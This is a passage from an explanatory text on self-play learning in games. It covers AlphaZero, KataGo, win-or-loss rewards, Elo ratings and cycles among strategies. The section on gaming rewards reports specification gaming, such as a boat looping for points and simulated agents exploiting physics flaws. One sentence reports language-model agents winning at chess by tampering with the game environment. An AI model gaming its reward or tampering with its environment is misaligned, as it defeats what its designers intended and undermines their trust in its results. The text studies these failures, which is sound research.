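AlphaZero applied almost the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess, in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own) and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported the first results. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), published in *Science* a year later, gave the full account and included longer matches.

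AlphaZero made AlphaGo Zero's method less specific to Go. It predicted the expected result instead of the probability of winning, so it could count a draw as 0. It did not use rotations or reflections of the board, because pawns in chess and shogi move in only one direction. It also always generated games with the latest network, without first requiring that network to win 55% of games against the previous best. The chess, shogi and Go versions used the same network design and settings, except for the learning-rate schedule and the amount of exploration noise, which was larger for games that typically have fewer legal moves.

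Chess had seemed poorly suited to this kind of search, which averages the evaluations of many positions. For four decades the best chess programs had used alpha-beta search, an efficient way of computing the minimax value of a position to a given depth. Silver and colleagues suggested that averaging works better with a neural network because the network's evaluations contain occasional large errors. A minimax search selects extreme values, so it tends to carry the largest errors back to the position where the search began, whereas individual errors tend to cancel in an average.

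During training, AlphaZero generated games on 5,000 TPUs, with 800 simulations per move, and updated the network on 16 newer ones. This took about nine hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. The 2017 account put the number of training games at 44 million for chess and 24 million for shogi. In the final matches, which Silver and colleagues reported in 2018, AlphaZero ran on one machine with four TPUs:

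| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero's result |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, 2016 computer champion | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | Elmo, 2017 computer champion | Won 91.2% of games |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after the same number of training steps | Won 61% of games |

Repeated training runs reached similar strength, so the results did not depend on one lucky start. The learning procedure carried over from game to game, but each game needed its own network. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

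### The dispute over the Stockfish match

The chess result in the 2017 announcement was 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses in 100 games. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, told Chess.com that the match was "not particularly meaningful". As Doggers reported in *AlphaZero Chess*, Romstad objected to several of the conditions:

- Both programs had exactly one minute per move, which made Stockfish's methods for spending extra time at critical moments useless.
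- Stockfish ran 64 parallel search threads, far more than its developers had properly tested.
- It had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed, much too little for so many threads.
- The version was a year old.

Romstad expected a higher proportion of draws under normal conditions. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that AlphaZero was using a Google supercomputer while Stockfish had something like a laptop. He was confusing training with play, since AlphaZero used thousands of TPUs to learn but four in the match. Even so, there was no simple way to equalise the hardware, because Stockfish could not run on TPUs. Romstad also called the "4 hours" of training AlphaZero needed to overtake Stockfish highly misleading. Four hours on 5,000 processors equals more than two years on one.

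The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) reported further criticism from José Camacho Collados, an AI researcher and international chess master. DeepMind had not released its code, so outsiders could not check the result. The ten sample games were all AlphaZero wins, and DeepMind had published none of the games AlphaZero lost to Elmo.

The 1,000-game match addressed most of the objections to the conditions. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the computer championship. According to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018), Stockfish also had 32 gigabytes of memory for analysed positions and access to endgame tablebases, which give the exact result of every position with few pieces. AlphaZero won further matches against a January 2018 version of Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book, though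 the book helped Stockfish win a substantial number of games as White. Some of AlphaZero's losses probably came from slightly randomising its opening moves, which it had to do to avoid repeating games against a fixed book.

Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%. Counting a draw as half a win, AlphaZero's score fell from 64% to 57.5%, which cut its estimated advantage from about 100 Elo points to about 52. The drop is too large to be chance, but AlphaZero itself had changed between the matches, so the conditions may not explain all of it. "155 wins to 6" makes the gap look larger than it was, but the later match leaves no serious doubt that AlphaZero was stronger than that version of Stockfish on the hardware each program used.

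The hardware question was never fully settled. Silver and colleagues estimated that one of AlphaZero's TPUs was roughly as fast as a high-end graphics card, but cautioned that the designs were not directly comparable. They also found that AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time. Pete reports that Stockfish came out ahead only when it had 30 times as much thinking time as AlphaZero. DeepMind eventually released 210 chess games and detailed pseudocode, but not the program or its trained networks. Volunteers and other companies provided independent evidence that the method worked by building their own versions.

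### Search without the rules

AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out which position followed each move, but DeepMind's next program, MuZero, learned a substitute for them. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes how MuZero's network converts the current position into a set of numbers called a hidden state. For each move the search considers, a second part of the network converts one hidden state into the next, and a third estimates the move probabilities and value there. Training only requires a hidden state to produce the right predictions, not to correspond to a recognisable board.

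MuZero planned without using the rules of the game. It remained superhuman at chess, shogi and Go, and set a new standard on a collection of Atari video games, which have no simple list of rules for a search to use. The rules of the real game still determined which moves were legal in the actual position and who had won, so the final result remained as exact a check as before.

### How KataGo cut the cost

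Few organisations could afford to train AlphaZero. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation for Go, used 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for about two weeks. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, which overtook ELF after 19 days on at most 28 GPUs of the same type. KataGo used about 1.4 GPU-years, roughly a fiftieth of ELF's 74. It won 239 of 400 games against ELF with 1,600 simulations per move.

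KataGo also starts from random play and uses no human games. Wu measured the value of its improvements by removing each one from a shorter training run of about two days and estimating how much longer training then took to reach the same strength:

| Improvement | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Short searches on most turns | 1.37× |
| Extra simulations for noise moves, with later pruning | 1.25× |
| Network layers that summarise the whole board | 1.60× |
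| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30× |
| Predicting the score and who owns each point | 1.65× |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55× |

KataGo mixed short and deep searches because the network's two targets have conflicting needs. The value output gets only one result per game, so it needs many games. The policy output needs deep searches, because a shallow search rarely differs from the network's prediction enough to correct it. At first, KataGo ran 600 simulations on a random quarter of turns and 100 on the rest, and trained only on positions from the deep searches. This averages 225 simulations per turn, so the same computing power produces well over twice as many games as running 600 on every turn.

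Wu noticed that even when AlphaZero's noise led the search to try a good move, a poor first evaluation could stop the search from trying it again. KataGo therefore guarantees a minimum number of simulations to moves tried because of the noise. Most of these moves are still bad, so KataGo subtracts the extra simulations before training the network, unless the move has turned out well.

Predicting ownership gives the largest speed-up in the table. When the network loses by half a point, a list of who owns each of the 361 points shows which part of the board it misjudged, which the result alone does not. Schraudolph and colleagues had used the same idea on a nine-by-nine board in the 1990s. The extra targets are as exact as the result because the rules assign every point when the game is scored.

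Multiplied together, the six factors come to about nine, well short of fifty. Wu thinks this is an underestimate, because several of the improvements were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended, and attributes some of the remaining difference to engineering. Wu did not have the resources to reproduce ELF's or AlphaZero's training for a controlled comparison.

### The strongest engines in 2026

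KataGo greatly reduced the compute needed for strong play and became the strongest publicly available Go program. Its developers have continued to train it by self-play to make it stronger. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), which found ways to beat it, puts the training of KataGo's later networks at more than 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times as much as the original run.

Stockfish, the leading chess engine, now combines the approaches that it and AlphaZero used in their 2017 match. It still uses alpha-beta search on ordinary processors, but a small neural network has replaced its hand-made evaluation of positions. Much of that network's training data comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that set out to reproduce AlphaZero. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021), the project trains networks on its data, uses those networks to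 generate more, and makes the data free for others to use. Stockfish 14's network was trained on billions of positions evaluated by Leela and billions evaluated by Stockfish itself.

Stockfish's dependence on Leela has grown. According to the Stockfish team's announcement of version 19 (2026), the engine's network was trained on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. The team reports that Stockfish consistently finishes first in engine championships and that the new version gains up to 44 Elo points on its predecessor. Stockfish's network thus learns largely from Leela's estimates, which researchers can check directly only where the true result is known. Leela learned to make those estimates from the wins, draws and losses in its games against itself.

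## When is win or loss enough as a reward, and can it be gamed?

AlphaZero trained on the results of its games, so it gained nothing from play that looked good but did not win or draw. Programs trained on another measure can score well on it without doing what their designers wanted. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective but not the intended one. A win-or-loss reward avoids this problem when winning is the intended objective, but only under conditions that held for AlphaZero and can fail elsewhere. Some games also produce wins and losses too rarely for a beginner to learn from them.

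### Points instead of a finish

The best-known failure comes from CoastRunners, a video game in which players race boats. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program trained to maximise its score in the game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles, timing each lap to hit them as they came back. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet the program scored 20% more on average than human players.

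The game computed the score exactly, by fixed rules, as reliably as a referee checks for three in a row. An exact score can therefore still be gamed if it measures the wrong thing.

Krakovna and colleagues treat the boat as a case of badly designed reward shaping, which means giving a learner extra rewards on the way to the final result. Shaping can change which policy is best, but one form of it, called potential-based, does not. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and for a move from s to s′ pays a bonus of

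F(s, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the boat's potential is the fraction of the course it has covered. Going from 0.2 to 0.5 earns 0.3, and drifting back costs 0.3, so a circle in the lagoon earns nothing. Over a whole game the bonuses add up to the final potential minus the initial one. If every final state has a potential of 0, that sum is the same however the game went, so the bonuses can't make a losing policy look better than a winning one. (This version assumes that early and late rewards count equally.)

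### Wins that nobody intended

Rewarding the win itself avoids the mismatch between scoring points and winning, but a program may still find a way to win that has little to do with the game. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes compiled by Joel Lehman and others, describes a contest at a form of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One evolved program made moves very far from the rest of the play. Opposing programs tried to enlarge their internal copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the game.

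Flaws in a simulated world can have the same effect. In a 2019 hide-and-seek study by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, two teams learned by self-play in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The reward was zero-sum, with the hiders gaining whenever all of them were out of sight and the seekers gaining otherwise. Seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it over the hiders' walls, because the simulator let them drag a box while standing on it. Hiders learned to get rid of ramps by forcing them out of the play area through a flaw in the contact physics. The hiders eventually learned to defend against box riding by locking the boxes in place first, but self-play had only made both teams better at the flawed game and had not fixed the simulator.

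Researchers have also seen language-model agents win at chess by tampering with the game environment.

A surprising win can be legitimate. Krakovna and colleagues cite AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, which astonished experts and proved pivotal. They place such moves on a spectrum with exploits and say there is no objective way to separate the two. I think that is too pessimistic for board games, because we can ask whether the same moves would have won on a wooden board with a human referee. Move 37 passes that test, unlike the distant noughts and crosses.

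### What has to hold

A result is safe from gaming under two conditions. The first is that the agent can affect the result only by making legal moves, and that those moves affect it only as the rules specify. Krakovna and colleagues note that designers commonly assume an agent can't alter its own task specification, which is true in a sealed simulator but not for an agent acting in the real world. AlphaZero could only choose among legal moves, and none of them could alter the referee program or its opponent's memory. In the noughts and crosses contest, every move was legal, but moves also affected the other programs' memory. An agent that can run commands on the computer hosting the game has many more ways to affect the result outside the rules.

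The second condition is that the coded rules match the intended game. A faulty referee program still gives exact results, but for a different game. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *GameSmith*, where they had a language model write new two-player games as training material. They tested their automatic checks by planting faults in three known games. When they inverted the function that decides the winner, the rewards still summed to zero, every game still ended and illegal moves still brought a penalty, so all the checks that replayed the game against itself passed. The fault showed up only when they compared results with a second version, which a different model had written from the same description.

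That comparison can't catch a misreading that both versions share, so Li and colleagues checked ten of the accepted games against their descriptions by hand. Eight matched exactly. One of the others rounded its scores, which changed the winner in 12 of 20,000 random cases. Even an old game can have this kind of mismatch. One attack on KataGo relied on passing early and on the difference between computer and human scoring in Go.

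When both conditions hold, a program can raise its win rate only by winning more games of the intended kind against the opponents it meets.

### When wins come too rarely

A learner that never earns a reward can't learn from it, even if the reward is impossible to game. Booth, Knox and colleagues observe that rewards matching a task's true goal are often sparse, for instance 1 for success and 0 for everything else. Designers often replace them with denser rewards found by trial and error, which brings back the risk of gaming seen in CoastRunners.

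Backgammon and Go largely avoid this problem, since even random players finish their games. Other games give no reward until the player has made a long run of correct moves. Suppose a player must reach a square 20 steps away in exactly 20 steps, and at most two of the four directions bring it closer at any point. A player moving at random will succeed, on average, at most once in 2^20 attempts, or about a million.

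Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, built games like this by making players of small card games walk across a grid to the square for the action they wanted. A player who failed to arrive in time forfeited. With walks of 20 steps, ordinary self-play made no meaningful progress at Goofspiel, a bidding game, although it learned the game easily without the walking.

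Starting some or all training games partway through solved this. Lanier and colleagues took the starting positions from 1,000 recorded games whose players walked correctly but chose their actions at random. The programs then learned to walk and to play without any change to the reward.

Starting games from saved mid-game positions can teach the wrong strategy when players have hidden information. How often an opponent holds a strong card in a given situation depends on how that opponent plays, but saved positions fix that frequency artificially. In a game that Lanier and colleagues designed to show this, training only from saved positions left exploitability above 0.7, while ordinary self-play brought it close to zero. Starting half the games normally, and telling the program which kind of start it had, largely removed the bias.

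### Extra rewards in Dota 2

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, used shaped rewards. In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the system acted every fourth frame at 30 frames a second, so each player made about 20,000 decisions. The result at the end of the game gives very little information about any one of those decisions.

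OpenAI therefore added rewards for things that usually help a team win, such as collecting gold, gaining experience and destroying enemy buildings, and a penalty for dying. These shortened the delay between an action and its reward. They could also be gamed in a new way, because two copies of the same program could both collect more by leaving each other alone. To prevent this, OpenAI subtracted the other team's average reward from each player's, which made the rewards zero-sum.

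The shaping made a large difference. In 2018 OpenAI reported that it had trained an earlier one-against-one version with rewards only for winning and losing. That version learned about ten times more slowly and reached a semi-professional level, well below the best version trained with shaped rewards.

### Win or loss alone in Generals.io

A more recent program learned another real-time game without shaping. In Generals.io, players build armies on a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares, see only the area around their own territory, and win by capturing the square that holds the opponent's general. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network from random play with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. They used a policy-gradient method, which makes moves more likely if they led to better results than expected and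 less likely if they led to worse. The program trained only against its current self, without a pool of past versions or any human games.

Training took seven days on four GPUs. In a two-month trial on the game's public ladder, the program ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games. It beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. The first score is decisive, but the second is less so, because two equal players would produce a split at least that wide, in either direction, about 6.5% of the time. Straka and colleagues point out that the weekly standings are one continuous record, not ten separate tests. The program's overall lead is hard to dispute, though some of its advantage may come from speed and steady attention, since the game has a turn every half second.

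The program would have had almost nothing to learn from if it had started with the full game. The generals begin at least 17 steps apart, random players almost never capture one, and games that lasted 2,048 turns ended with a reward of 0 for both sides. Straka and colleagues instead began with the generals two to six steps apart and widened the distance in stages, moving on when the program beat a random player in at least 60% of 512 games. This changed the starting positions but not what counted as a win. The last stage used full-game distances, which should limit the kind of bias that Lanier and colleagues found.

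Shaping would have made early training faster. In a comparison with four runs for each type of reward, the shaped runs were 150 Elo points ahead after 24 hours, equivalent to winning about 70% of games. After 48 hours the lead was 90 points, or about 63%. Straka and colleagues suspect that the lead narrows further with more training, but they did not run the shaped version as long as their final program, which trained on roughly ten times as much data. An earlier program by Straka and Schmid had needed shaping because self-play without it settled on an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit.

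Fast simulation made it practical to reward only the final result. The new simulator can run more than 40 million turns a second on one GPU. Straka and colleagues checked its rules by replaying 10,000 ranked games, and it matched the official game on every square at every turn. However, self-play games averaged about 730 turns, while a Dota 2 game involves about 20,000 decisions, so this success does not show that OpenAI Five could have succeeded without its extra rewards.

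### Language models that practise on small games

Researchers have also used wins and losses to train language models, hoping to improve their reasoning on other tasks. Pengyu Cheng and colleagues (2024) did this with a word game. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had a model play both sides of three text games: noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a three-card version of poker), and a negotiation over resources. At each turn the model wrote out its reasoning and then its move, but the only reward was the final result.

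One seat in a game may be better than the other, so Liu and colleagues kept a running average result b for each seat in each game and trained the model on A = R − b, where R is the result. If the first player averages 0.3, a win from that seat counts as 0.7 and a loss as −1.3. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its score on mathematics problems fell from 35% to 12%.

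With it, the models improved on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, none of which involved the games. The table shows average scores. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained each model to imitate games won by a larger model.

| Model | Before | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
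| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The advantage over imitation held up when Liu and colleagues repeated the smallest model's training with three random seeds, and doubling the number of games to imitate did not close the gap. Test scores also depended on the opponent. A model that trained at Kuhn poker against itself averaged 43.4 on the tests, but one that trained against a fixed Gemini model averaged 33.4, slightly below its score before training. The second model's win rate against Gemini still rose from 0% to 62.5% during training, so the reward reinforced reasoning that won games but did not help on the tests.

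These controls leave open whether games are better practice than ordinary problems. Training the smallest model on mathematics problems with known answers gave an average of 46.0, a little above self-play's 44.5. Li and colleagues made a closer comparison by having a larger model either play games or solve non-game reasoning problems, then training smaller models to imitate equal amounts of its output. They averaged the results over 13 tests:

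| Model | Before | Non-game problems | SPIRAL's three games | GameSmith's games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 |

The non-game problems did about as well as SPIRAL's games on three of the models and far better on the fourth, so much of the benefit seems to come from practising written reasoning of almost any kind. When Li and colleagues removed the reasoning and kept the answer format, the first model's average fell to 28.8, so learning the format does not explain the benefit. Games have a practical advantage because they need no answer key, and a wider variety of games helped every model. Self-play after the imitation stage, with an improved running average, added 0.3 to 2.8 points.

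It is also unclear whether self-play gives a model new abilities or makes it use old ones more reliably. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares models by whether they solve a problem at least once in many attempts, and finds that self-play did not take them beyond the limits of the original model. The self-play models had trained on coding problems they generated themselves, so the finding may not carry over to zero-sum games.

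Other successors to SPIRAL have used other rewards in addition to the game result. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) included a cooperative card game and rewarded valid formatting and short answers. An invalid move ended the game with a 10-point penalty, while the best possible game result earned 4 points. Their general model's average on seven tests rose from 60.7 to 62.8, slightly below the 63.8 they measured for SPIRAL, but MARSHAL did more than SPIRAL to help groups of models working together.

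Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, object that a win rewards a trick specific to one game as much as reasoning that would work elsewhere. When they ran SPIRAL's code themselves, the model scored 45% on one mathematics competition, below the untrained model's 50%. That is a difference of two questions out of 40, and they used far less computing time than Liu and colleagues, so it is weak evidence against the original result. Their remedy was to have GPT-4 grade the reasoning in each game and to train on

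A_mod = A_game · φ + 0.2ψ.

Here A_game is SPIRAL's reward, φ is a grade from 0 to 1 for how general the reasoning is, and ψ is a grade from −1 to 1 for how well it develops over the game. Their model scored 60% on the same competition. But the reward now depends on a judge's opinion, and a model can learn to please the judge. If φ is 0, a win with ψ = −1 gets a reward of −0.2 and a loss with ψ = 1 gets 0.2, so training favours the loss.

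## Does a program that beats its earlier versions become stronger?

Even when no program can game the reward, it measures results only against the opponents a program plays, which in self-play are mostly recent versions of itself. Samuel, Pollack and Blair, and the AlphaGo Zero team all promoted a new version once it had beaten the old one often enough. This guarantees progress if skill is transitive, meaning that a player who beats another also beats everyone the other beats. Most games are only partly transitive, and rock-paper-scissors is not transitive at all, so a new version can beat the old one without becoming stronger against other opponents.

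### What an Elo rating assumes

The usual measure of strength is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. It gives each player a single number r and predicts that player i will beat player j with probability

p_ij = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(r_i − r_j)/400)).

Player i's predicted chance of beating player j, p_ij, depends only on the difference between their ratings. After each game, player i's rating changes by K(S − p_ij), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is typically 16 or 32. A player rated 200 points above an opponent has a predicted 76% chance of winning. With K = 16, that player gains about 4 points for a win and drops about 12 for a loss.

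Under this formula, odds multiply. If A beats B three times for every loss, and B does the same to C, then A should beat C nine times for every loss, or in 90% of games. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues showed in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) that one number per player can reproduce a whole table of win rates only if every group of three players satisfies this rule.

Elo ratings predict results badly when three players beat each other in a circle. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, and each player wins half their games. Elo ratings settle where each player's predicted number of wins equals the actual number, so all three get equal ratings. The formula then gives each player a 50% chance of winning every game, even though the results are certain.

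Balduzzi and colleagues found a milder case in the published results of seven AlphaGo variants and Zen, another Go program. One variant used AlphaGo's value network and another its policy network:

| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo | Extended Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value variant against policy variant | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy variant against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value variant | 60% | 42% | 55% |

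Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The last column comes from an extension that gives each player two more numbers, a and b, and adds a_i b_j − b_i a_j to the scaled difference in ratings. This term lets the model rate A as favourite over B, B over C and C over A at once. The extended model should fit the same results better because it has three numbers per player instead of one, but it also predicted every favourite correctly.

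### Copies of a player

Elo ratings also depend on who else is in the pool. Take three players in a circle again, each winning 99% of games against the next, and add an exact copy of C. B now nearly always beats two of its three opponents, while A nearly always loses to two of its three. The average log-odds of winning, which were 0 for everyone, become 1.15 for B and −1.15 for A, although nobody plays differently. Elo ratings fitted to an equal number of games for each pairing would put B about 180 points above A, which predicts that B wins 74% of their games when A actually wins 99%. Self-play is especially prone to this distortion because it fills the pool with near-copies of one program.

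Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to prevent copies of a program from changing the ratings. In their method, two managers each choose a program from the pool, and each manager's payoff is the log-odds of their program beating the other's. They find the equilibrium of this game, taking the most even mixture if there are several, and rate each program by its average log-odds against that mixture. For the original three players, the equilibrium gives each a weight of 1/3. After C is copied, A and B still get 1/3 each and the two Cs get 1/6 each, so every rating stays at 0. If one program is the favourite against all the others, it gets all the weight, and the ratings measure how each program does against it.

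Nash averaging has its own weaknesses. Its ratings depend on which players are in the pool. With only rock and paper, for example, it would put all the weight on paper. The ratings can also change abruptly. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, three players are each favored against the next in a circle, and all have a rating of 0. As soon as the favorite in one pairing changes, one player's rating drops to −1.5, or odds of about 4.5 to 1 against.

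Elo has remained popular despite these problems. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, uses it, according to *Deviation Ratings* (2025), which introduces another method that ignores copies. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) finds that Elo predicts well when each player has few games, even if its assumptions are false, because richer models need more data to estimate their extra parameters. Once players have many games, the richer models do better. *Online Learning of Counter Categories and Ratings in PvP Games* (2025) tries to combine the advantages of both by keeping the single rating and adding a category for each player's style, with a learned correction for styles that counter one another.

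Small samples can also produce false cycles. *Game Arena* (2026) ranked language models on 31,472 games of Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles, and found a strict order with no cycles. Elo and several voting methods gave the same ranking. Yet random samples of 1,000 of these games contained about two cycles on average. A cycle is therefore weak evidence unless each pairing in it has enough games to rule out chance.

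### How self-play goes round in circles

In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) proved that every game of this type is the sum of two parts. In the transitive part, each result is the difference between two ratings. In the cyclic part, each player's wins and losses cancel out. For a table of win rates, a player's rating in the transitive part is its average margin above or below 50%, counting its margin against itself as 0. The three Go programs give:

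| Pairing | Margin over 50% | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value variant against policy variant | +20 | −7 | +27 |
| Policy variant against Zen | +50 | +23 | +27 |
| Zen against value variant | +10 | −17 | +27 |

In every row, the cyclic part is larger than the transitive part. But a cyclic part does not always mean that players beat each other in a circle. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each in 75% of games, the order is clear, but A's margin over C is not the sum of A's margin over B and B's margin over C, so the calculation leaves a cyclic remainder. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) describes real-world games in its subtitle as transitive but not additive.

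Self-play repeatedly replaces the current player with one that beats it. If the game is transitive, each new player also beats all the earlier ones. In a cyclic game, self-play can run forever without making progress. An example is a softened rock-paper-scissors in which paper beats rock, scissors beats paper, and rock beats scissors, each in 56% of games. Each new version would pass AlphaGo Zero's 55% test, given enough games, and each promotion would be worth about 42 Elo points. A program that started with rock would be playing rock again after 30 promotions, even though its apparent gains would add up to more than 1,250 points.

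Testing a program against every earlier version would reveal this cycle, but would miss a cycle that training has not yet completed. For example, someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is simply better. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that any program that looks worse than another might belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has found.

### The spinning-top hypothesis

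How much this matters depends on how much cycling real games contain, and at what levels of skill. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues proposed in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that the strategies in games people enjoy form the shape of a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the amount of cycling at that level. The top is widest in the middle because average players can have many different styles that counter one another. It narrows at both ends because there are fewer ways to play very well or very badly.

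Czarnecki and colleagues proved that long cycles exist by constructing strategies that identify themselves with their opening moves. If each player can send n bits of information through its moves while both a win and a loss remain possible, about 2^n strategies can each encode a different number, decode the opponent's, and play to the result listed for that pair in a lookup table. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle through all the strategies. Noughts and crosses allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies. In Go, each player can send at least 1,000 bits by filling one half of the board in a chosen order, so Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies.

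Nobody would play these strategies to win. The proof shows that the middle of the spinning top can be extremely wide, but not that the top narrows towards expert play. Czarnecki and colleagues tested the narrowing by experiment. For eight small board games, including noughts and crosses, Connect Four and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, they created about 1,000 players per game from search programs of different depths, some of which tried to lose. They then found the equilibrium mixture of all the players, removed every player in it as the first cluster, and repeated this with the rest. A large cluster means that it takes many players to cover each other's weaknesses.

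The clusters were largest at middling skill in all eight games, and also among 900 players from the training of AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II. In Colonel Blotto, a game theorists study in which players divide a fixed number of troops among several battlefields, the clusters instead kept growing towards the highest skill levels. Kuhn poker, which theorists also study, looked similar.

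The nine matching games support the claim about experts less strongly than they might seem to. In noughts and crosses, the deepest search in the experiment reaches the end of the game, and perfect players can't beat each other, so cycles among the very best players are impossible. The AlphaStar players are also not a neutral sample of StarCraft strategies. As Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge, later players trained to beat the earlier ones, which had never trained to defend against them, and this alone helps produce the narrow bottom.

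### Cycles in human chess

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human play. They collected more than a billion games from two chess sites and sampled 120,000 a month from the larger one, Lichess. In every year they examined, the clusters were largest and three-way cycles most numerous at ratings of about 1300 to 1700, and both measures fell on either side. Most players' ratings are also in this range, and they suggest that the many counter-strategies there may be one reason players stop improving.

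Sanjaya and colleagues, however, treated each band of ratings as a strategy. A cycle in their data means that, on average, players in one band outscored those in a second, who outscored those in a third, who outscored those in the first. Averaging over thousands of people hides most differences in style, so these cycles may have little to do with the counter-strategies of individual players. When two bands had no games against each other, the researchers filled in the result that Elo predicts. Elo predictions can't form a cycle. Missing pairings are probably most common at the highest and lowest ratings, where there are fewer players, so filling them in this way may have narrowed the ends of the spinning top. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, again using bands of ratings.

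### What the hypothesis predicts for expert programs

If the hypothesis is right, beating the previous version should become a more reliable sign of progress as a program improves. A program that starts near the highest level of play, because it searches ahead or has learned from experts, should need little protection against cycles. This would help explain why AlphaZero could train against only its latest version.

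A strong program does not necessarily beat every weaker one. The strict version of the hypothesis divides strategies into layers and requires every strategy in a higher layer to beat every strategy in a lower one. Real payoff tables rarely meet this requirement, so the experiments used a looser condition, that each cluster's best mixture does at least as well as any mixture from a lower cluster. Under this condition, a strong program playing alone can still lose to a much weaker strategy, because it does not have the rest of its cluster to cover its weaknesses. In Go, KataGo lost to an adversary that amateurs could beat. This result refutes the strict version for Go but is compatible with the looser one, which compares whole clusters.

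### Training against more than the latest self

The simplest remedy is to keep the past versions. In fictitious self-play, each new version trains to beat an even mixture of all the earlier ones. If the first version plays rock, the next plays paper. Counting a win as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, paper then averages 0.5 against the mixture of rock and paper, while scissors averages 0, so the third version also plays paper. Scissors does as well as paper once the pool holds one rock and two papers. New versions keep switching between the three moves, but each move's share of the pool approaches one-third. In any two-player zero-sum game, the mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium.

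Even weighting wastes effort on old versions that the program has long since overtaken. Policy-space response oracles, which *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced, make the weighting adjustable:

1. Start with a pool containing one policy, which plays at random.
2. Play the policies in the pool against each other to estimate a table of results.
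3. Use the table to choose a mixture of opponents, such as the pool's Nash equilibrium.
4. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning to do as well as possible against that mixture.
5. Add it to the pool and return to step 2.

If each new policy trains only against the newest one in the pool, the method is ordinary self-play. If it trains against the pool's equilibrium mixture instead, a pool that starts with rock adds paper, then scissors. The pool is then complete, because nothing beats an equal mixture of the three.

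Balduzzi and colleagues compared different weightings on Colonel Blotto and a similar game. Equilibrium and even weights did about equally well, and both did far better than self-play. A new variant did even better by training each policy in the equilibrium mixture only against opponents it already beat or tied, so different policies developed different strengths. Researchers still use the basic method. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) uses both it and neural population learning, a version in which all the policies share one network, to generate varied policies to study.

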